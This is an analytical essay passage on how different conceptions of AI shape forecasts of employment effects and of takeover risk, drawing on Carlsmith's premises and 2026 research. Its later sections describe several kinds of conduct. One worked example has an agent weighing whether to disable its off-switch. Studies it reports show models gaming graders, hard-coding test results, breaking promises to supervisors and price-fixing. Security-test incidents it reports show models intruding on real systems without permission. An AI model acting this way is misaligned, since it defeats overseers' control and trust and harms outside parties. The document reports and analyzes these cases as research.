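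The conception of AI also affects forecasts about new work. Brynjolfsson reports that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. If machines can only copy what people already do, people will do new tasks at first, but an AI agent that can learn an unfamiliar task as quickly as a person may take those too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that earlier machines left people obvious roles, such as loading materials or operating the machines, but that AI may not leave such roles.

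None of these links is logically necessary. Mechanical looms have no aims and don't imitate people, but wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply when the looms spread in the early nineteenth century. So AI could be a tool and still do more than assist the people who now do the work.

### A job with ten tasks

An invented example shows how much depends on each step. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and machines learn to do seven of them. A study that counts "jobs at risk" may record the whole job as lost. A task model instead tracks the hours people work on each unit of output, which fall to 30% of what they were. Then:

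employment = hours per unit × units sold

All the figures below are illustrative, with the starting level of each set at 100%.

| What happens | Hours per unit | Units sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do seven tasks, sales stay the same | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Machines do seven tasks, sales double | 30% | 200% | 60% |
| Machines do seven tasks, sales quadruple | 30% | 400% | 120% |
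| Only four tasks are worth automating, sales grow by half | 60% | 150% | 90% |
| Machines do seven tasks, two new ones appear for people, sales double | 50% | 200% | 100% |
| An agent does all ten tasks | 0% | Any level | 0% |

If output doubles, employment falls by 40%. It rises only if output grows to more than three and a third times its old level. How likely that is depends on the elasticity of demand (ε), which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the machines cost almost nothing to run and the price falls in proportion to the hours, sales grow to 0.3^(−ε) times their old level. Employment is then 0.3 × 0.3^(−ε), or 0.3^(1−ε), times its old level, so it rises only if the elasticity is above 1. For example, employment falls to 55% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 183% at 1.5.

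The machines may also do the seven tasks for only slightly less than the workers did. The price then hardly falls, sales hardly grow, and employment drops to not much above 30%. Machines that save little money can therefore be worse for these workers than machines that save a lot.

The agent conception matters most for the last of the job's ten tasks. If AI automates nine tasks, a tenfold increase in sales would restore employment to its original level, but if it automates all ten, no increase would. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether AI can do the tenth task may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the job. The agent's owner might also want someone to check its work, which would add an eleventh task and bring the job back in a smaller form.

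### Counting jobs and counting tasks

The best-known estimate in this debate is from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. They gave each occupation a single probability and counted everyone in an occupation above 70% as being at high risk. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at only 9% in a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Optimistic Blindspot*, Horváth's dissertation on Hungarian AI developers, uses these two papers to outline the debate. It cites the OECD paper for the view that low-skilled workers will see the biggest changes but mass joblessness is unlikely.

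Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's own estimates, not from a lower opinion of machines, but applied them to survey data on individual workers' tasks. One bookkeeper may spend nearly all their time entering invoices while another spends half of it advising clients, and a single probability for "bookkeeper" doesn't capture the difference. Looking at workers individually, they found that few had jobs made up almost entirely of tasks that machines could do.

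Treating an occupation as one block resembles the mimicry conception, because in both cases the machine either replaces the worker or doesn't. Frey and Osborne's method has the same effect as that conception even if they didn't hold it. Readers can miss this effect if they look only at how forecasters describe AI and not at the unit they count. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, since both cover only what is technically possible and leave out prices, demand and new work.

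A third number is almost the same as the first. Researchers from OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI found that GPT-4 and likely companion software could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers, as Tawil reports. The researchers were estimating assistance with individual tasks, and they counted a task as "exposed" if AI could at least halve the time it takes. If half of someone's tasks take half as long, the hours needed per unit of output fall to 75% of their previous level, and a one-third rise in sales is enough to preserve employment.

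Experts don't seem to rely much on exposure when they forecast jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and this measure of exposure. Each economist saw only ten of 43 occupational groups, so the test could have missed a weak relationship.

Counting tasks can also make jobs look safer than they are. Brynjolfsson points out that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist but can't do the job's 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. But the technology of 2018 mostly classified and predicted things, so the result is weak evidence about systems that write, use software and carry out long projects. Someone who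 thinks of AI as agents would expect the number of such occupations to rise above zero.

### Acemoglu's productivity calculation

Economists use the same kind of reasoning for the whole economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In round numbers, the calculation is:

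TFP gain = tasks exposed × share worth automating × saving on labor × labor's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.007

The first factor is the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, based on the same exposure ratings as the 46% figure. The second, taken from a study of computer vision, is the share of that work that would be profitable to automate within ten years. The third is the saving in labor costs, averaged from experiments in which people used AI for writing and customer support. The fourth is labor's share of a task's cost, since wages are only part of that cost. Multiplying the four gives a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or around 0.07 percentage points a year.

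The third factor, a 27% saving for employers, reflects a conception of AI as a tool that a person works with. Someone who expects AI to act as an agent would say that the experiments measured the wrong thing, and might put the saving at 80% because AI would replace the person. By itself, this change raises the ten-year gain only to about 2%. If agents are also worth using for 80% of the exposed work, the gain rises to 7%. If they can also do half of all work rather than a fifth, it rises to nearly 18%, or about 1.6% a year. These alternative values are illustrative. Because the factors multiply, changing only one of them does not produce a dramatic result.

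Even if all three factors that depend on AI are set to 100%, the gain is 55% over ten years, or about 4.5% a year. Acemoglu's formula is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable long before that point. People who expect explosive growth rely on a possibility the formula leaves out, that AI could also do the research that improves AI and everything else.

However, forecasts based on the same conception can still differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also began with the tasks that GPT-4 could do but made different assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks worth automating. They estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, seven to nineteen times Acemoglu's figure.

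*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a different objection, that such calculations treat AI as a one-time change in production and ignore its slow effects on what a society knows. AI might add to general knowledge, or people might stop acquiring it because they can ask a machine. Forecasters holding any of the four conceptions could leave these effects out.

A small productivity gain may not help workers. Acemoglu thinks the most plausible outcome is that productivity rises while workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. This can happen when the machines are expensive, as in the ten-task example, because they take over the work without making the product much cheaper.

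### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson argues that the mimicry conception affects jobs more directly, by influencing what people build. Turing's game gave generations of engineers the goal of matching human abilities. A machine that matches a worker can replace that worker, who then loses bargaining power over pay and, eventually, political influence. Machines that do what people can't instead make the people who work with them more valuable. The "trap" is a society where most people are no longer needed for production and lack the influence to change that.

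According to Brynjolfsson, three groups push in this direction. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know it can be done. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. Governments tax wages more heavily than investment. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work but 20% on long-term capital gains, so a company that earns a billion dollars without employees generates much less tax than one that earns the same amount with a thousand.

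Brynjolfsson's main argument for building something other than human-like AI is a thought experiment. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, tunics, horse-cart repairs and bloodletting for the sick. They would still have had nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of what people value today comes from goods that nobody made then. The argument is convincing against automating only existing tasks, but less so against human-like AI as such, because a machine that could do everything the Greeks did, including inventing things, would have gone on to invent new goods.

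Replacing people is also harder to separate from assisting them than the essay's main argument implies, and Brynjolfsson concedes in a footnote that the distinction can be "trickier in practice". If software lets one paralegal do the work of five, it has assisted one person and may have replaced four. A law firm could use the same software to dismiss staff or to take on clients who couldn't previously afford a lawyer. The outcome depends partly on how closely the software resembles a paralegal, but also on the firm's plans and the number of such clients.

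A definition of AI can also contain the forecast's conclusion. Brynjolfsson quotes Nilsson, who proposed the employment test, as writing that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most paid tasks. Anyone who adopts this definition and then predicts that human-level AI will be able to do most jobs is repeating the definition, though they may also be predicting when such AI will arrive. Being able to do the work is also only the first step towards an effect on employment.

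### Who believes which forecast

Vicsek (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, criticizes the main expert positions on employment using the sociology of expectations, the study of how statements about a technology's future change what people do about it now. Vicsek argues that experts "give agency to technology", divide into hopeful and fearful camps, and play down their uncertainty. This can make some futures seem inevitable and keep others from being discussed.

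Agency in Vicsek's sense differs from the rational-agent conception. When Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, says that AI "will eliminate jobs", the sentence makes AI the actor, but Dimon needn't believe that AI has goals. Employers eliminate jobs, and they may do so because of a tool. Dimon's sentence leaves out the decision about whether automation is worth it. Such wording is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster sees AI as an agent, but it gives someone coding the forecast a good reason to check whether it covers employers at all.

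*Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, by Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, comes closer to measuring how conceptions of AI relate to beliefs about jobs. They collected 485 articles on the future of work published in the Belgian press between 2015 and 2021 and identified seven recurring stories. In "Augmentation", people and computers collaborate and improve each other's work. In "the Singularity", AI surpasses human intelligence, and in "Job Destruction", automation causes mass unemployment. The others concern retraining, a society run on data, shorter working hours, and a future in which the rich abandon everyone else. Most articles contained several stories.

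Some forecasts in the articles clearly use a conception of AI as a premise. Luc Steels, who directed an AI laboratory in Brussels, told a newspaper in 2018 that fears of mass redundancy were overblown because real intelligence requires creativity and AI can't see beyond patterns. His argument fails without that view of AI. The economist Anna Salomons was just as hopeful, but her argument hardly depends on what AI is. She relied on history and human nature, saying that employment has followed productivity since the Industrial Revolution and that people "will always come up with new work".

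Dries and colleagues then asked 570 people how likely they found each story, on a scale from 1 ("No, I can't see this happening") to 5 ("Yes, and much faster than we believe now"). The respondents were technology experts, writers and journalists, economists and labor market experts, policymakers, and engaged citizens. All five groups gave their highest ratings to retraining and Augmentation. Job Destruction averaged 2.77, just below 3 ("Yes, in the distant future"). Of the five groups, technology experts rated Augmentation highest, economists rated retraining highest, and writers and journalists rated Job Destruction highest.

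People who believed in the Singularity were somewhat more likely to believe in Job Destruction (a correlation of 0.30), and those who believed in Augmentation were somewhat less likely to (−0.21). These correlations account for about 9% and 4% of the variation in people's answers. They are also partly circular, because both stories already contain part of a forecast about jobs. Dries and colleagues counted full automation of jobs as an example of the Singularity, and technology "enhancing rather than replacing human labor" as an example of Augmentation.

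Personality predicted people's forecasts about as well. Belief in Job Destruction correlated at −0.22 with optimism and at 0.25 with the feeling that powerful people control what happens. Correlations this small predict a person's forecast only slightly better than chance, although Dries and colleagues joke that "we can't predict the future of work, but we can predict your prediction". Even so, a gloomy person may both picture AI as a rival and expect it to take people's jobs, without either belief causing the other.

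### The economists' reply

Economists can reply that they disagree about adoption and demand, and that what AI is hardly comes into it. Tawil's map of the debate mostly supports them. It has three camps:

| | The alarmed | The patient | The excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Dario Amodei, the economist Anton Korinek | Narayanan and Kapoor, Acemoglu | The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan |
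| **When AI will do many work tasks reliably** | Within five to ten years | More than ten years | Views vary |
| **How strongly AI will create new jobs** | Weakly | Moderately | Strongly |

Tawil finds two underlying disputes, one over how fast AI will improve and spread and the other over how many jobs it will create. Neither is about what AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, are in the same camp as Acemoglu, whose case rests on task shares and costs. Members of the excited camp disagree about when AI will do many tasks reliably, and even about whether the outcome they hope for is likely or merely possible. The economist David Autor, for example, thinks it is possible.

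A forecaster's conception of AI can affect both disputes, over how easy adoption will be and over how many new jobs will appear. Alarmed forecasters expect easy adoption partly because they imagine AI as a "drop-in remote worker", which would need little more adjustment than a new employee. They expect few new jobs partly because they think AI could handle some jobs from end to end. Patient forecasters reply that AI is brittle and makes up facts, and that changing how an organization works is difficult. If AI turned out to be a capable agent, the first two objections would weaken. The third would remain, though it might matter less if agents could help with the change.

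The most direct evidence for the economists' reply comes from Karger and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey described three levels AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology" that can write a decent literature review. In the moderate one, it is "an effective collaborator" that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can write a prizewinning book and negotiate the contract for it.

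The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Asked what they actually expected, the median economist predicted annual growth of 2.5%, close to the recent rate. The written explanations pointed to slow adoption, aging populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Here are the economists' median forecasts for 2050 in the slow and rapid scenarios:

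| Economists' forecast for 2050 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 52% | 45% |
| Annual growth in output per hour worked | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 25% | 62% |

Unemployment barely changes because, unlike the first row, it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. About 62% of American adults are now in the labor force. Rapid progress would lower that share by 7 percentage points, but 2.8 of those points would be lost with slow progress too. The remaining 4.2 points, applied to some 270 million adults, come to about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. This figure is the difference between two hypothetical scenarios, and some of those people might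 have left work by choice.

The economists were also very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in its summary of the paper that the economists' median 80% range for labor force participation in the rapid scenario was 45.5% to 61%. The lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving work.

Given the same rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the company employees and policy researchers combined. The groups also differed over which work would be left. In that scenario, AI can outperform all paralegals and clerical workers, but economists still expected office and analytical jobs to make up about a fifth of employment in 2050, as they do now. Superforecasters expected 16%.

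The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each source of disagreement or uncertainty contributed to the spread in the economists' forecasts. For growth in 2030, only 0.3% of the spread came from disagreement over how likely rapid progress is, while 16.1% came from disagreement over what would happen within a given scenario. For labor force participation in 2050, the figures were 0.2% and 39.7%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

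That is strong evidence that economists who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about jobs. But the first figure in each pair was almost bound to be small. Economists thought rapid progress unlikely and expected it to add only about a percentage point to growth in 2030, so giving it a probability of 20% instead of 7% made little difference to their forecasts. Karger and colleagues show that the choice of scenario can account for 89% of the spread between two invented forecasters who expect rapid progress to add several points.

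Two economists may also have pictured different AI systems while reading the same description. Karger and colleagues admit that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could be about AI's abilities. They think the effect was small, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. One respondent might imagine the prizewinning author as software that a publisher uses, and another as a competitor that sets up its own publishing house. The method would count any resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

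The wording of the scenarios makes this hard to check. AI's role changes along with its abilities, from assistant to collaborator to something that outdoes people, so the forecasts can't show which change the economists were responding to.

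## How the conception enters an estimate of takeover risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a well-known estimate of takeover risk, divides the worry into six premises and gives each one a probability. Unlike the scenarios given to the economists, it lets a reader who pictures AI differently change only the premises that depend on that picture and recalculate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

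The argument applies only to systems with three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough for the system to predict what would follow from gaining power over people, for example by getting more computing power or preventing a shutdown.

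AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance its objectives.

Carlsmith uses a loose form of the rational-agent conception. He doesn't require the system to maximize expected utility, have long-term goals or keep the same goals in all circumstances. Even a system that can only answer questions could fit this conception.

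Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies the figures so far.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** by 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| **Difficulty:** systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
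| **Damage:** some deployed systems do seek power, causing harm of, say, over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** the loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The probability of takeover alone is 5.4%, the product of the first five premises, because the sixth is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if feasibility and incentives were certain, the original estimate would rise only to 9.9%. So if the new estimate rests on the same six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four.

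The premises about difficulty and damage depend on a distinction between failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed, whereas one who steals from the company is competently doing something the company doesn't want. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that resemble the thief. A nuclear meltdown does terrible damage, but the contamination doesn't adapt to evade cleanup. A strategic system with bad objectives would work against the people trying to stop it, so Carlsmith thinks the problem could grow until people can no longer correct it.

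### Changing the conception in the calculation

Someone who holds the tool conception might expect little demand for strategic planners. Carlsmith lists several reasons to agree: tasks such as translating or classifying proteins don't seem to need plans, specialized systems often have advantages over general ones, and the risks of agents may push developers toward other designs. Suppose this reader lowers the incentives premise from 80% to 20% and accepts everything else:

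0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013

The total falls to about 1.3%. The other conceptions would change different premises. All the changes in this table are illustrative, not anyone's published estimate:

| Conception | What changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Incentives fall from 80% to 20%, because instruments do the job | 1.3% |
| **Mimicry** | Difficulty falls from 40% to 20%, because copies of people inherit ordinary restraint | 2.6% |
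| **Rational agent** | Incentives rise to 95% and damage to 80%, because agents are useful and seek power | 7.5% |
| **Optimizer** | Difficulty rises from 40% to 80%, because every measure has flaws to exploit | 10.3% |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, but a disagreement unrelated to what AI is can change the total just as much. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's picture of agents but trusts governments and companies to stop them early might lower the probability of the disempowerment premise from 40% to 5%, which gives a total of 0.6%. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster thinks of AI as a tool.

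A forecaster who gives a low figure for incentives also has to consider more than customer demand. Carlsmith gives the example of a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. Manufacturers there have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, training one general planner might be the cheapest way to automate many different tasks, or planning might develop inside a system built only to predict text.

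Multiplying the six probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, which is difficult. Someone who sees AI as a tool and gives the incentives premise 20% must then estimate the later premises for a world in which companies badly want agents. Having been wrong about incentives in that world, they would have reason to doubt other comforting ideas too, such as the idea that agents are easy to keep harmless. The 1.3% figure omits this adjustment because it uses Carlsmith's numbers for the remaining premises.

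The resulting error can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the theory that AI is hard to control and the theory that it is easy to control. The premises about difficulty, damage and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of being true under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. Each premise then averages 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. It is higher because if the difficulty premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other two premises likely as well.

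Skeptics see a different problem with long arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of events, and that the disaster would not occur if any one of them failed to happen. That is true of any one scenario, but a writer can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A takeover could also happen in a way that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

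### Instrumental convergence

Carlsmith's case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's argument that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means. Many AI experts have never heard the term. Money, computing power and continued operation would help both an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paper clips. Carlsmith defines power in the same way, as the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives.

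Imagine an agent that cares only about finishing a job. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. It could disable the switch, but people might notice and shut it down at once. If the chance of being caught is 20%, disabling the switch lowers its chance of success to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If the chance of being caught is only 5%, disabling the switch raises its chance of success to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

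This agent neither fears death nor loves power. Its goal is the same whether it is weak or strong, and only its skill at escaping notice differs. Good behavior by a weak agent is therefore limited evidence of how a strong one would behave.

The reasoning holds only if the agent can plan, its model of the world includes the switch, and more power would help it achieve its goal. The agent must also care less about people's wish to stop it than about the job. If it values stopping on request above everything else, it will leave the switch alone however skilled it is. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so developers can avoid the problem if they can reliably give an agent a goal that is an exception.

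The rational-agent conception includes a goal, a model of the world and planning, so instrumental convergence follows from it fairly directly. It doesn't follow from the tool conception, because a tool has no goals of its own. An AI that imitates people might seek power because many people do, but it would be copying a habit, and it could just as well copy the habits of people who don't.

A bare optimizer, such as the heating controller described earlier, can't plan to protect itself, so the optimizer conception leads to instrumental convergence only if the search produces a planner. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who gives natural selection as a precedent. It doesn't plan, but it selected so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who plan.

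### The case for each conception

The main argument for the tool conception is that software doesn't acquire aims by itself. Yampolskiy's catalog of skeptical objections includes two versions of this argument, that AI can be just a tool and that drives for self-preservation and control don't appear unless someone programs them in. Carlsmith offers some support with his impression that people have often been wrong to assume AI would need a certain human ability to do a task because humans use that ability. Self-driving cars, for instance, work without much understanding of the broader situation around them.

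The usual reply, as with Karnofsky's proposal, is that markets will turn tools into agents. Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who points out that people want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about which route to drive. The change could happen gradually. Someone might approve every action at first, later only the unusual ones, and eventually just read a weekly summary.

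Tools can also combine to form an agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with four systems. The first proposes plans, the second predicts their effect on earnings, the third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though none of them does so alone. This is a problem for Drexler's picture of AI as many separate services, although a person could still do one of the four jobs and act as a check.

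The market argument explains why people would build systems that act, but not why those systems would want anything beyond the job. Someone who wants to reach a destination, for example, has no use for a car that thinks about acquiring computing power. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness as a reason to expect agents, and would be substantially reassured to learn that non-agentic systems could do the same work.

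The tool conception doesn't rule out every kind of takeover, either. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over work, culture and government to AI systems until institutions no longer serve human interests. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Carlsmith's calculation counts only losses of control that come from AI systems' objectives, so 1.3% would understate the total risk even for someone who holds the tool conception. Jedlička finds the gradual accounts unlikely because they describe a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organized against technologies and changed their course.

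The mimicry conception leads to a mixed forecast. A system that learned from a vast amount of human writing has picked up how people keep promises and ask permission, but also how they lie and make excuses. A forecaster might reasonably expect it to act like a decent professional most of the time and to go wrong in the ways people do. Human executives have talked themselves into fixing prices, for example, and in a September 2026 assessment Anthropic recalled that its model Claude Fable 5 had done so during a business test, although it had previously described the practice as unethical.

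Others reply that imitation is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, and this can make a model behave very differently from anything in its human examples. Human habits are also less reassuring in a system that people can copy thousands of times.

Forecasters who favor the optimizer conception can cite the behavior of current models. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety lab Redwood Research, these models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems. The lab calls motives of this kind "fitness-seeking". A model that aims for a high score has no clear reason to behave well when the process that scores its answers is absent or easy to fool. In the extreme case, it might try to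 take over the scoring process.

An optimization process can produce a system that does not itself optimize. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. It was repeating a habit that had worked, not pursuing the coin or the reward. Even a model that does want high scores may want only to pass its current test, which gives it less reason to plan a takeover than lasting ambitions for the world would. Redwood Research describes ways fitness-seeking could still lead to human disempowerment, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative.

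The rational-agent conception adds the possibility that AI systems will protect their goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease can foresee that it would do less toward that goal if its developers gave it a different one. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, or to behave so well in training that nobody sees a need for one. If it behaved well for that reason, it would look like an agent that shared its developers' goals.

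For this to work, the agent's goal has to reach beyond the current task and survive training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may instead favor agents that simply want high scores, because an agent with a hidden goal has to take the extra step of working out that high scores serve that goal. Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that training will produce even this simpler motive. Developers also may not need to give an agent all their own values. Carlsmith suggests that a system could count as aligned if it shut down or asked for guidance whenever it met a situation its designers hadn't planned for.

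### Evidence from 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, there were few experiments on what AI systems aim for. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, have since measured "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want.

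Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

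| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The lower rate is more informative because the late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents. The model became honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though, according to the documents, the company's leaders preferred a finished task. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run, while the model's preferences between other parties changed little. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

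These results support the optimizer conception most, but not its simplest form. The late version of o3 acted on a belief about its grader, which requires a fuller model of the world than a heating controller has. The results fit poorly with the claim that AI does what its user directs. However, these versions had no safety training, which companies normally add before they release a model.

The experiment also can't show why a model tries to please its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, as the optimizer conception suggests, or it might be protecting some other goal from change, as the rational-agent conception suggests. Both motives fit the definition of reward-seeking and produce the same behavior while a grader is present. The behavior would differ if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model with another goal would then have no reason to keep pleasing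 it.

It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, but this was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may differ too much from o3's for a direct comparison. Still, one run of one company's model is a narrow basis for a forecast about AI in general.

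Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

In training, fitness is how strongly an answer gets reinforced, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader, and these answers succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training copied only the successful answers, the share that mention the grader would rise to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%, after one round. The share would rise because answers that mention the grader succeed more often, even though the mention itself isn't rewarded.

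In the paper's small simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not become more or less common. The mimicry conception is therefore part of the explanation, because what a model has copied from people helps determine which traits training can amplify.

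Reward-seeking may be especially likely to spread during training, because working out what the grader wants can help with any task, while a trick for passing coding tests helps only with coding. If developers divide the same amount of training among 100 kinds of task instead of 10, each specialized trick gets a tenth as much practice, but the general strategy gets as much as before. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model of this and finds that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

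Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. All this supports the optimizer conception as a description of training, but it doesn't show what kind of system the training produces. Honesty could also become more common if honest answers tended to score well, and a habit of pleasing graders would not necessarily develop into a desire for power.

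Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated.

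Anthropic changed its mind after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Another model correctly identified its target as real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often in replays that included signs it lacked permission.

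These incidents support part of the rational-agent conception. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and gained access to other people's systems because this seemed to help with the exercise, which is instrumental reasoning on a small scale. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination with other agents. Its findings also contain no evidence that the models were protecting their goals. Someone with the tool conception could say that people told a system to attack something, with its usual safeguards off, and it attacked the wrong thing. But a tool in Karnofsky's sense would have displayed its plan and waited for a person to decide.

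Anthropic was judging its own models, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The configuration error is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorized actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. In a simulated version of the most serious of the four incidents, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

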